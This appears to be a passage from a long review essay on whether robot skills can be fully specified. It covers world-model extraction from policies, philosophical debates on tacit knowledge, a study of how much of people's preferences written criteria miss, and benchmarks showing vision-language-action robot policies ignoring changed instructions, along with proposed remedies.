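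A perfect table gives the chance that a mug will slip if the arm lifts it by the rim, and the chance if the arm lifts it by the handle. Nayebi proves that even these exact chances do not generally determine whether a particular mug that slipped when lifted by the rim would also have slipped if lifted by the handle.

### From knowledge of the world to skill

The theorem supports the view that goals can specify knowledge they don't explicitly describe. A policy can meet the required failure rate across a wide set of goals only if it knows the transition probabilities to within the error bound.

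However, the goals in the proof test for this knowledge almost directly. None of them contains the number 0.2, but the right choice between few slips and many depends on how often the mug slips. Harwood and colleagues object that this class of goals "feels unnatural". Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also work, but they do not show that ordinary household tasks would.

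The required competence is also hard to reach. Suppose a robot's chance of achieving one sub-goal is 1% lower than the best possible. If a goal repeats that sub-goal 11 times, the robot's chance of completing it is 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895, of the best possible, which is below the 0.9 needed for a failure rate of 0.1. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state and the goal, it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 at some depth. Current robots fall short much sooner, as the VLA policy π0.5 did when familiar elements appeared in unfamiliar combinations.

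Lu and colleagues therefore propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a simulated maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their check, and the agent consistently found nearly the best route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops. The check could help engineers learn which parts of a task a robot understands, but it requires the transition's true probability or a good estimate of it, so it is best suited to simulators and well-measured systems.

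The theorem's assumptions about the environment do not fit robots well either. The number of states must be finite, the transition probabilities must never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. But the probabilities change as gripper pads wear out, and once a mug shatters, the robot cannot return to a state in which it was whole. Rounding can make the number of states finite, but seven joints with 100 positions each have 10¹⁴ combinations, before counting any objects.

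Richens and colleagues suggest that extracted world models could help people check whether a capable agent's plans are safe, but such checks would be weak for rare accidents. If a mug cracks once in 1,000 lifts, the error bound at a depth of 500 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.002, twice the probability of a crack. A policy can therefore meet the theorem's condition even if its choices imply that mugs never crack.

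Being able to recover a model from a policy does not show that the agent represents or uses one, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. An observer could calculate the probabilities from a list of the correct first action for every either-or goal, although nothing in the list makes predictions. Such a list would be very long for a wide set of goals, so a trained network probably stores something more compact, but the theorem does not establish what. Finding out requires examining the network itself, as was done with the probes and memory transplant in the blind navigation agent. The extraction can also miss knowledge, because an agent that plans badly may choose the wrong button despite having an accurate model.

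The theorem also does not determine which of several equally good movements a robot will make. Two policies for the three-link arm could reveal the same probabilities even if only one of them avoids the vase. When the goal is only to touch the point, exact knowledge of how the arm moves does not make a policy avoid anything else.

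## Skills that resist being put into words

The theorem of Richens and colleagues turns a policy's choices into a table of facts about its environment. But some philosophers had already argued that no collection of facts amounts to a skill. If they are right, and a specification can contain only what somebody can state, it may be impossible to specify a skill completely.

### Knowing how and knowing that

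In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) distinguishes knowing *that* something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing *how* to do something, such as swim. He opposes what he calls intellectualism, the view that people act intelligently only because they first consider suitable truths or rules. He imagines a good chess player who teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player can recite them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

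Ryle's main argument is a regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs one version of it from three assumptions:

- Anyone who performs an action uses their knowledge of how to perform it.
- Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some fact.
- To use their knowledge of a fact, a person must consider that fact.

Suppose a chess player moves her bishop. By the first assumption, she uses her knowledge of how to make the move. By the second, this is knowledge of a fact, and by the third, she has to consider that fact. But considering a fact is also an action, so she must use her knowledge of how to do that. This is knowledge of a second fact, which she must consider too, and so on. She would have to consider infinitely many facts before moving the bishop. People do move bishops, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Ryle concludes that knowing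 how cannot be defined in terms of knowing that.

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, adds that a rule is always too general to fit every detail of a situation. "Grip harder if the mug slips" doesn't specify how much movement counts as slipping or how much harder to grip. An engineer can add a second rule to settle this, but someone or something has to apply that rule too. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point about sets of instructions, concluding that at least some skills must work without any guidance.

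Defenders of intellectualism reject the first and third assumptions. A clumsy person who trips uses no knowledge of how to trip, though a clown who trips on purpose does. Someone leaving a room can, without thinking about it, use their knowledge that turning the knob opens the door. If people can use facts automatically, the regress never starts. The regress argument therefore refutes the idea that people silently rehearse rules before every skilled act, but a skill could still consist of factual knowledge that people use without rehearsing it.

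### A fact known in a practical way

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended such a view in a 2001 paper. According to Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021), that paper started the current debate and remains highly contested. On their account, a person who knows how to swim knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for them to swim. The person must also think of that way of swimming under a *practical mode of presentation*. A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. For example, a visitor can think of the same street as a line on a map or as the street she is standing in.

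The requirement is meant to handle an obvious counterexample. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way she could swim too. The beginner now knows the relevant fact, but she might drown if she jumped into the pool. Stanley and Williamson can reply that she thinks of the method only as what that swimmer is doing, not in the practical way.

Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that thinking of swimming "practically" just means knowing how to swim. Stanley later tried to do without it, suggesting that the beginner has learned only how she could swim after training, whereas knowing how to swim requires knowing how she could swim in her present physical state. But a good swimmer who lost her memory of how to swim could learn how she can swim in her present state by watching a recording of herself from the day before, and she would still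 sink.

The philosopher Carlotta Pavese makes the idea more precise by comparing it to a computer program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can execute, so anyone who represents swimming this way can swim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026), Julia Tanney objects that adding a mode of presentation only postpones Ryle's problem, because the person must still think of the fact under the *correct* mode.

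This dispute has limited bearing on specification. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, a beginner can hear a true sentence about how to swim and still be unable to swim, because the sentence states the fact without giving the listener the practical way of thinking about it.

### Polanyi's bicycle and Collins's three kinds

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the bicycle as an example of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers to the left, and the turn pushes the bicycle upright again. In a steady turn, the lean angle θ and the speed v determine how sharply the path must curve:

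1/R = g tan θ / v²

Here R is the radius of the turn and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a lean of 2°, the radius is about 73 metres at 5 metres per second and about 18 metres at half that speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule. Polanyi adds that nobody could ride by calculating it, and that it leaves out other factors that matter in practice.

Polanyi summed up his view as "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts two of his other examples. People can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually cannot say how, and a pianist who pays attention to her fingers begins to falter. Riding a bicycle differs from recognizing a face in that a physicist can write down a rule for balancing, even though the rider cannot.

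The sociologist Harry Collins sorts such cases by what makes the knowledge tacit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguishes three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, because they keep it secret, assume that everyone has it or do not realise that it matters. A technician might never mention that she cleans the gripper pads every morning.
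- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Balancing on a bicycle is an example.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part. Riding in traffic requires it, because what other road users expect differs between places and changes over time.

Collins thinks that machines can reproduce somatic knowledge, since they need not share the limits that make it tacit for people. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reports Collins's view that the physics of cycling can be explained in principle, but that people cannot compute fast enough to use it. Cheng disagrees, arguing that in a skill such as butchery, the best wrist angle depends on the depth of the blade, which depends on the earlier force, which depends on the earlier angle. In Cheng's view, no set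 of if-then rules can capture quantities that continuously affect one another, so such a skill cannot be written down, however fast the reader computes.

This is a good objection to short lists of if-then rules, but not to written descriptions in general. The equation for the bicycle relates continuous quantities in a single line, and engineers routinely write systems of equations in which every variable affects the others. A digital controller that balances a bicycle would also be a counterexample, because it consists only of discrete instructions and numbers of limited precision.

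### Specifying an outcome and specifying its content

The argument from tacit knowledge against complete specification has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Skilled agents cannot say all they know.
2. A specification contains only what its author can say.
3. Therefore, no specification captures the skill.

There is good evidence that some skills resist being put into words. Ryle describes a wit who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but can't give a recipe for either. Yet Ryle also holds that it is always possible in principle, if not in practice, to state why a skilled person tends to succeed. In his view, the skill comes before the rules. People already knew how to fish and cook when Izaak Walton wrote maxims for anglers and Mrs Beeton wrote recipes.

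The person who writes a specification also doesn't need to have the skill. A physicist who has never ridden a bicycle could write the equation for balancing one. The argument therefore works only if *nobody* can say what the skilled agent knows, which is doubtful for balance and more plausible for humour.

The second premise has a different problem. Suppose an engineer trains a simulated cyclist to stay upright. The cyclist earns a reward of 1 for every step in which it leans less than 45°, and the attempt ends when it leans further. This specification contains no rule for balancing, but a cyclist that steers away from the lean soon falls and earns nothing more, while one that steers towards it keeps earning. If training succeeds, the cyclist will turn more sharply when it is slow than when it is fast, roughly as the equation requires, even if the engineer has never seen the equation. This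 relationship between speed and steering follows from the simulator's laws of motion, so the engineer does not have to specify it. The robot hand that learned to pivot a block between two fingers is a similar case.

The example shows two ways to specify a skill. A *content* specification states what the skilled agent does, such as how far to steer for each lean and speed. An *outcome* specification states a test that the result must pass. An author can use an outcome specification to pick out behaviour they could not describe, just as a speaker can use "whoever finishes first" to pick out a runner whose name they don't know. The argument from tacit knowledge therefore works against content specifications when nobody can state the content, but not against outcome specifications.

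Specifying an outcome can still leave the desired behaviour underdetermined, since a robot cyclist that rides in small circles around a car park also stays upright. Whoever writes the specification must also be able to state the test. "Stay upright" is easy to measure, but "ride gracefully" is not. When people can recognise a good result but not define it, engineers can train a system on people's comparisons between examples. This method relies on people's tacit knowledge of how to judge the skill rather than how to perform it.

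Polanyi argued that even recognising a good problem requires a tacit sense of what its solution will be like. The computer scientist Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that a test that recognises solutions and a generator that proposes candidates are enough, without anything tacit. Chuma and colleagues accept that game-playing and theorem-proving programs from AlphaGo to AlphaProof support Simon on this point, but they object that the search in these programs relies on learned weights that nobody can put into words. The test checks the finished proof, but it does not explain why the program tried one step and not another. In the same way, a sensor can confirm that the cyclist is upright without revealing how it balances. The objection shows that the test leaves the skill unexplained, but it does not show that a test is a poor way to produce the skill.

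### Learned weights as a description

A defender of complete specification might reply that the weights are an explicit description. Suppose the cyclist's network has four inputs (lean, rate of lean, steering angle and speed), two layers of 64 units and one output. It has 4,545 adjustable numbers. Together with the network's design, these numbers determine how the cyclist steers in response to any input, and a patient person could calculate the steering by hand. The numbers fit on a few dozen pages, and an engineer can copy them into an identical bicycle, which will then balance equally well. This agrees with Collins's view of somatic knowledge. A person who memorised all the numbers would still fall off, because people cannot do the arithmetic in time.

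The weights of a robot that has learned to ride a bicycle are a complete record of the skill and can be copied, but nobody wrote them as a specification or could revise them the way an engineer revises a rule. If the owner wants the bicycle to lean less in the rain, there is no line about rain to change, and altering one number may affect the steering in many other situations. Nor can the owner read the weights to check whether the robot will cope with a steep hill.

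People can read and amend a network to some extent. If a network has only four inputs, an engineer could plot the steering against lean and speed and might recognise Polanyi's rule in the curve. Researchers have decoded collisions from the memory of a blind navigation agent and redirected OpenVLA, a robot policy, by editing its activations. These methods recover or change particular things that a network represents, but they are far from giving a readable account of the whole skill when a policy takes camera images and has billions of weights.

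Ryle would probably not have credited the cyclist with knowing how to ride. He points out that a clock keeps good time and a well-drilled seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but people do not call either of them intelligent, because they meet standards without applying them. A skilled person is also ready to notice mistakes, correct them and learn from other people's examples. A policy that recovers from a slip does some of this, but it will not learn from the slip if its weights no longer change. These limits may keep the machine from having knowledge in Ryle's sense, but they do not affect whether it has a competence.

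### Measuring what written criteria miss

In October 2026, a group led from Stanford University published *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to measure how much of people's judgement written criteria fail to capture. The group collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, along with 317 million judgements of them. These judgements were decisions that people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted, which stories won prizes and which jokes readers voted for. From these the group made 42 tasks in which a model had to predict which texts people had preferred.

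For each task, three models predicted people's decisions about texts. The first used only automatic checks by programs, such as whether a change to some software makes a failing test pass. The second also used criteria written in words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles, and a language model scored each text on each criterion. The third learned directly from the texts and people's decisions, and also used the scores. The *articulability gap* is how much better the third model predicts the decisions than the second.

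The researchers scored each model by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other text. Guessing scores 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

share = (score with criteria − 0.5) / (score of full model − 0.5)

For votes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the model with criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share is therefore 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, and the gap is the remaining 43%. The gap varied considerably by field:

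| Field | Share that the criteria miss |
|---|---|
| Creative writing and peer review | 34–39% |
| Humour | about 15% for votes on jokes |
| Coding | at most 15% overall, 8–28% in single tasks |
| Mathematics | at most 15% overall, 8–26% in single tasks |
| Law and journalism | at most 15% overall |

The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but written criteria such as misdirection captured most of what made jokes popular. Ryle's wit may be unable to name his recipes, but others may still be able to. The automatic programs captured only about a third of what the written criteria did, the lowest proportion in any field.

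Missing criteria alone do not seem to explain the gap. For the writing forum, increasing the number of criteria from eight to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that further searching would raise it only to 0.668. They also estimate that using an ideal language model as judge would change the score by at most 0.031 in any task. Correcting for irrelevant clues that the full model might have exploited, such as the time of posting, lowered its score but still left an estimated gap of at least 34% for the writing forum.

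The gap also matters when choosing between papers. When the two models disagreed about which paper would attract the most citations, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. Two people who read texts with large gaps often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, which are easy to name but hard to define precisely enough for a model to detect.

Criteria tended to miss more of the predictable preference when more people had taken part in the judgement. In peer review, for example, they captured 64% of it when papers were judged by prizes and 58% when papers were judged by citations. This fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, but the correlation across tasks was moderate (0.46), and crowds and prize committees differ in ways other than size.

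Spangher and colleagues decline to call the gap tacit knowledge. They have ruled out several other explanations, but they have not shown that what remains is something people know and cannot say, or separated somatic from collective knowledge. The criteria came from automatic searches and a large collection of existing guidelines. No expert wrote any for the study, and an expert might be able to state some of what the search missed.

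The gap could also understate what people leave unsaid. A language model that scores a story for "deliberate contrasts of image and tone" must already be able to recognise such contrasts, because the criterion does not explain how. Ryle made the same point about applying maxims. Some of the judgement that the study counts as articulated therefore comes from the model's training.

### What an embodied version would need

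The study concerns how people judge texts, so it provides no figure for walking or grasping. A version for movement would need many recordings of robots or people doing the same tasks, with force and touch data as well as video. Each attempt would also have to be judged, both by its physical results and by people who know the task. One model could use path length, jerk and contact force calculated by programs, another could use criteria written by coaches, and a third could learn directly from the recordings. The researchers would have to ensure that the third model did not succeed by recognising a particular laboratory, camera or robot.

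Judging a movement is a different skill from making it, however. To measure how much of the skill of making it the experts' rules leave out, engineers would have to build one controller from everything the experts can write down and train another on the task, using the same robot and sensors. In an invented example, a controller without any of the experts' rules succeeds in 10% of attempts, one with the rules succeeds in 40%, and the trained one succeeds in 85%. The rules then account for 30 of the 75 percentage points gained, or 40% of the improvement. As with texts, this figure would depend on how hard the experts had tried and how well the trained controller had learned the task.

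Such an experiment could also separate somatic from collective knowledge, which studying texts could not. If a computer balances a bicycle by following the written rules and a person who has learned the same rules falls off, the obstacle is that people calculate too slowly. If the computer balances well but annoys people when it rides through a crowd, the rules are probably missing something about how people expect a cyclist to behave.

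## What instructions leave out and whether they control the robot

People could easily say much of what they leave out of an instruction. Someone who asks a guest to put the mugs away knows which mugs and which shelf, and expects the guest to work this out. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge. It differs from the articulability gap, which concerns judgements that even a long list of written criteria fails to capture. A robot given such an instruction may be unable to fill in the missing parts, and may also fail to act on the words it does receive.

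### How people shorten a request

*The Human--VLA Communication Gap* compares the instructions people give with those that policies need. Fifty students with no experience of robotics watched videos of a simulated arm doing 15 tasks. For each task, they wrote how they would ask another person to achieve the same thing, producing 750 instructions in total. The researchers specified a human listener because people might speak more literally to a robot.

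They divided each task into events, such as moving one mug to one shelf. An event has three components: an action, an object and a destination. For a task with K events, they scored each instruction as follows:

coverage = (components stated, either by name or by description) / 3K

groundedness = (components stated by name) / 3K

decomposition = (events stated separately) / K

Suppose a white mug and a blue mug belong on the shelf and a spoon belongs in the drawer, so K is 3 and there are nine components. "Put the mugs on the shelf and the spoon in the drawer" covers all nine, for a coverage of 1. The listener must look at the scene to tell which objects "the mugs" are, so the instruction names only seven components directly, for a groundedness of 0.78. It groups the mugs, so it states two separate events instead of three, for a decomposition of 0.67. "Put everything away" gives the action,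 describes the objects only as a group and omits the destinations. Its coverage is 0.67, and its groundedness and decomposition are both 0.33.

The students' instructions grew much more slowly than the tasks did:

| Events in the task | Words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

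The students still conveyed most of the content of the longer tasks, but they stopped naming each object and describing each movement. Only 12% of instructions listed every movement when a simple rule covered the task, such as sorting food by colour, compared with 63% when there was no such rule. The only tasks without a rule involved a banana and a Rubik's Cube, so they apparently had just two events each. The sharp drop in instructions that listed every movement for longer tasks may therefore partly reflect the choice of tasks. People might list more steps if a long task had no pattern.

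### What the omissions cost a policy

The researchers define the *information gap* of an instruction u as the performance a policy loses when it receives u instead of a complete instruction:

Δ_info(u) = M(complete instruction) − M(u)

M is a measure of performance, such as the success rate. The complete instruction names every action, object and destination, and lists every event separately in a single prompt. The researchers tested three policies on 120 simulated tasks from RoboLab, using instructions that a language model had written in the forms people use. The VLA policy π0.5 did best:

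| Instruction | Success of π0.5 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **All 120 tasks** | | |
| Complete | 38.0% | – |
| Describes objects and destinations instead of naming them | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| States only the outcome ("the banana should be in the bowl") | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Omits objects and destinations | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| States only the intent ("I want the objects sorted by color") | 22.8% | 15.2 |
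| **Tasks with several events** | | |
| Complete | 23.5% | – |
| Groups several objects under one verb | 15.9% | 7.6 |
| Describes the objects as a set ("all the yellow objects") | 13.1% | 10.4 |

Leaving the action out of an instruction lowers the robot's success rate only a little, because the outcome usually makes the action obvious. Leaving out the outcome lowers it more, though some of that drop may come from how the simulator scores success. A person who wants room to work on a table might be happy to have the plates stacked at one end, but the simulator accepts only the result specified in its task definition. The researchers did not measure how often a human helper would have produced that result.

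For long tasks, people prefer forms of instruction that are among the hardest for the policy to follow. For tasks such as clearing a surface, 55% of the students' instructions gave only the intent, and 69% described the objects collectively. When instructions did both, π0.5 succeeded in 4.3% of attempts at tasks with several events.

When instructions stated an intent but gave no action, object or destination, π0.5 still succeeded in 18.8% of attempts, about half its rate with complete instructions. The policy was probably choosing a task from what it saw on the table. This helps when the obvious task is the one the person wants, but it means that the robot may succeed without relying much on the instruction.

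### The right words at the right moment

A policy can also fail when nothing is missing from the instruction. The researchers call this the *execution gap* and measure it in two steps:

Δ_org = M(one command at a time) − M(all commands at once)

Δ_state = M(one command at a time, with the arm returned home in between) − M(one command at a time)

In the first step, the policies receive the same commands one at a time. In the second, the arm returns to its usual starting position before each new command, while the objects stay where they are. All three policies improved at both steps. Giving commands one at a time raised the success rate of π0-FAST, a VLA policy related to π0.5, from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its starting position raised the success rate by 11.8 percentage points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions.

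The weights did not change, so the policies already had the skills to complete the extra tasks, but the original wording or starting position had not elicited them. Under Shah and colleagues' provisional definition of capability, which allows for a changed prompt, π0-FAST was already capable of these tasks. Testing it only with long prompts would have underestimated what it could do.

But giving commands one at a time changes more than the wording. The simulator checked when each event was complete and then issued the next command, or moved on when time ran out. A policy that receives the whole list has to track its own progress, and some of the improvement may come from removing that requirement. Returning the arm home also opened the gripper, and the movement did not count against the policy's time limit. The researchers present the reset as a way to test sensitivity to the starting position,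 not as a solution.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

To test whether a robot follows an instruction, an evaluator has to change the instruction and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Ordinary tests often don't do this. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, tests policies on the same tasks they trained on, with the objects moved only slightly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that a policy can score above 90% by remembering what to do in each scene.

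Researchers altered the scenes and instructions in a set of robot tasks. In one task, a robot arm had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm took the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on empty air. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", it still fetched the salad dressing. Moving objects or slightly changing the task reduced the success rate to nearly zero in most cases, although π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects.

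The nonsense instruction "xxx" is weak evidence about whether the robot follows instructions, because it doesn't specify another task the arm could have done. Two other benchmarks, LIBERO-CF and LangGap, keep existing scenes but change the instruction to a different task that is possible there. If the robot still does the scene's usual task, it has clearly failed to follow the instruction, and an object in an unfamiliar place can't explain the failure. LIBERO-PRO also includes changed tasks, but its changes to objects, positions and backgrounds mainly test whether a policy still works when the scene differs from its training. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on LIBERO-CF, π0.5 reached for the requested object first in 17.7% of attempts and completed the task in 12.3%.

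Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran the same kind of test on more policies and on real robots. They changed only the name of the object to pick up, always to another one that was visible and within reach. Two of the policies were VLAs. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, were *world-action models*, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. The table shows which object each policy approached or tried to handle:

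| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Scene's original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The policies usually handled the wrong object well. On the real robot, GR00T N1.7 completed the original task in 90.8% of the trials in which it had not been told to do that task.

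The words still had some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, the rate at which π0.5 completed the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in the scenes used for the table. It fell from 98.0% to 11.7% in another group of LIBERO tasks, which differ mainly in their goals. The scenes in that group probably contain fewer clues to the task, so the policy relies more on the instruction. These results contradict the broader claim in *LIBERO-PRO* that corrupting the instruction leaves behaviour unchanged.

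### Why a request can be readable and still have no effect

An instruction is *encoded* in a policy if it can be recovered from the policy's activations. A policy *obeys* the instruction if changing the instruction in the same scene changes the robot's behavior to match. Jiang and colleagues trained probes to identify the requested object from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, even though both policies usually went for a different object.

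A small invented policy shows how this can happen. Suppose that a robot has trained in two scenes, each of which contains tomato sauce and milk. In the first it always fetched the sauce, and in the second it always fetched the milk. Let s be +1 in the first scene and −1 in the second. Let r be +1 if the instruction asks for sauce and −1 if it asks for milk. The policy computes

output = 0.9s + 0.1r

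and reaches for the sauce if the output is positive and the milk if it is negative. During training s and r were always equal, so the output was always +1 or −1 and the robot never made a mistake. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would have worked just as well, as would any other pair that adds up to 1. The training data do not determine how much the policy should rely on the instruction.

If someone asks for milk in the first scene, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the robot fetches the sauce. A probe can recover r perfectly, because r is one of the policy's inputs. The request also measurably lowers the output, from 1 to 0.8, but not enough to change the choice. In a third scene that the robot associates with neither object, s would be 0, so r would determine the choice despite its small weight.

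Real policies are far more complicated, but Jiang and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Changing the instruction altered the actions the networks predicted at intermediate stages but did not reliably redirect the arm. Further training on the benchmark's demonstrations also reorganised the activations of π0.5. Before this training, requests for the same object produced similar activations, but afterwards the activations in the middle layers depended mostly on the scene.

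Jiang and colleagues' probes were highly accurate, but they read the activations at the words of the instruction, where the object's name had entered the network. Their accuracy shows that the network had not lost the word "milk", but the network might still have been unable to find the milk in the image. The researchers also estimate that instructions account for a fairly small share of what feeds into the actions, such as 9.7% for π0.5 on the real robot. As the invented policy shows, a small share can determine the action when nothing opposes it, so Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the small share causes the failures.

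### Two routes from a word to an action

Zhang and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause by blocking parts of the network. An instruction can influence the actions of π0.5 by two routes. In the first, which they call the grounding pathway, the parts of the network that process the image use the object's name to help locate the object, and the parts that produce actions then use the result. In the second, the direct pathway, the parts that produce actions use the instruction directly.

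They swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed in 200 attempts:

| Network | Closed on the moved object |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 |

The policy was therefore already using the image to find the moved object, but the direct pathway usually sent the arm to where that object had stood in training. With the direct pathway blocked in the original scenes, the arm still reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts. Both pathways lead the arm to the same place when nothing has moved, so the training demonstrations did little to favor one over the other.

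When Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object, three of the six policies they tested ignored the instruction and went to the location of the scene's usual task. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to where the requested object had stood during training. The instruction controlled where these three moved the arm, but the robot still didn't fetch the object.

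Jiang and colleagues had found that π0.5 went for the scene's original object instead. The two studies used different combinations of scenes and requests, which may explain why their results differ. If the sauce stands where the milk stood in training, an arm that moves to the milk's old position will pick up the sauce, and an observer will count that as going for the original object.

The two studies also give different impressions of whether π0.5 can find a named object. Jiang and colleagues show an example in which the network's attention stays on the tomato sauce after the instruction changes to barbecue sauce. Zhang and colleagues found that attention usually follows the object's name, with barbecue sauce as an exception. The policy may simply link some names to objects more reliably than others. Watching the arm therefore would not show whether a robot that reaches for the wrong bottle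 was unable to recognise the right one or recognised it but reached for another anyway.

### Preferences that nobody states

Some details left out of an instruction have no single correct answer. "Prepare an apple" doesn't specify whether to wash it, cut it or put it on a plate, and people want different things. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, built a benchmark of 290 such preferences. Of these, 75 are about the details of an action, such as how full to fill a cup, 135 are about choices such as where food belongs, and 80 are about the order of tasks.

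In each test, a model receives records of three earlier episodes of a person's behaviour, which may reflect several preferences at once. It then gets a vague instruction in a new scene and has to work out which preference applies and write a plan that follows it. Xu and colleagues score the plan by counting the steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct it. If the person always washes fruit first, the plan "take apple, cut apple, serve" has an error of 1 because it lacks the washing step.

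They compared models that planned directly from the episodes, models that first wrote down the preference they had inferred, and models that received the correct preference:

| Source of the preference | GPT-5.5, choices | GPT-5.5, order | Gemini 3.1 Pro, choices | Gemini 3.1 Pro, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans directly from the episodes | 6.07 | 21.92 | 8.72 | 24.51 |
| Writes down the preference first | 2.41 | 12.48 | 4.28 | 12.57 |
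| Receives the correct preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 0.16 | 10.24 |

Correct plans average about 16 steps for tasks with a preferred choice and 36 for tasks with a preferred order. Both models planned almost perfectly when given the person's preferred choice, so their difficulty with those tasks was mostly in inferring it. Tasks with a preferred order remained hard even when the model was given the order.

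Writing the preference down roughly halved the errors, but this comparison overstates the value of writing because the models that planned directly were not prompted to consider preferences. When Xu and colleagues told them to infer the preference without writing it down, the models improved substantially, and writing it down added a smaller gain. People can also read and correct their written preferences before the robot acts.

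The earlier episodes mattered much more for some preferences than for others. For where people keep their food, GPT-5.5 identified 92% of the preferred choices with the episodes and 82% without them, so common sense is apparently a good guide to most people's choices. For order, its accuracy fell from 78% to 19% without the episodes. Gemini did worse overall, identifying 58% of preferences with the episodes. But it had to interpret video, while GPT-5.5 received exact records of the objects and actions, so the results do not show which model reasons better.

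A home robot would also have to find the relevant episodes among everything it had recorded, then interpret the video. The main experiments leave out the 75 preferences about the details of actions, which are the closest to physical skill. The models only produce lists of steps, and a correct step such as "wash the apple" will not help if the policy that moves the arm associates this kitchen with cutting.

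### Making instructions count

One practical remedy is to put a language model between the person and the policy. It would turn "clear the table" into explicit commands and issue them one at a time, since policies did best with commands in that form. It would need a reliable way to tell when each command was complete, without the simulator's help. It also could not ensure that the policy followed the commands, because the policies in Jiang and colleagues' tests failed to follow explicit instructions like a request for the milk.

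Zhang and colleagues instead intervene in the network while it runs. π0.5 produces its movements by starting from random numbers and repeatedly adjusting them, and v is the adjustment it predicts at each step. Their method replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

where v_g is how much v changes because of the grounding pathway and v_d is how much it changes because of the direct one. They set a to 5 and b to 1, which strengthens the first and removes the second. In LIBERO scenes where they had swapped the requested object with another, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. No retraining was necessary. The method can't help when the grounding pathway contains no useful direction, as with the barbecue sauce.

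An older method, called CAG, amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, so it strengthens both pathways together. π0.5 first closed its gripper on a moved can of soup in 21 of 50 attempts without CAG, but in only 5 of 50 with it. Most of the other attempts with CAG ended at the butter, which stood in the soup's old place. When the instruction changed and the scene did not, as in LIBERO-CF, both methods raised success from 12.3% to only about 18%.

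Other researchers try to prevent the problem during training. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two tasks, each with its own camera angle, then swapped the angles. Many policies did the task that matched the angle instead of the one in the instruction. How often this happened depended strongly on the vision-language model the policy was built from. Using a larger model, or one with better scores on general benchmarks, did not reliably reduce the problem.

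Their remedy, *task scrubbing*, adds a classifier trained to predict the task from the image features, while the visual part of the network is trained to make those predictions fail. Because the features keep changing, they become an unreliable guide to the task, and using the instruction improves the policy's performance more. Gerigk and colleagues report that this often eliminates the reliance on visual cues, both in simulation and on real robots. Engineers have to tune the strength of the scrubbing for each model and setting.

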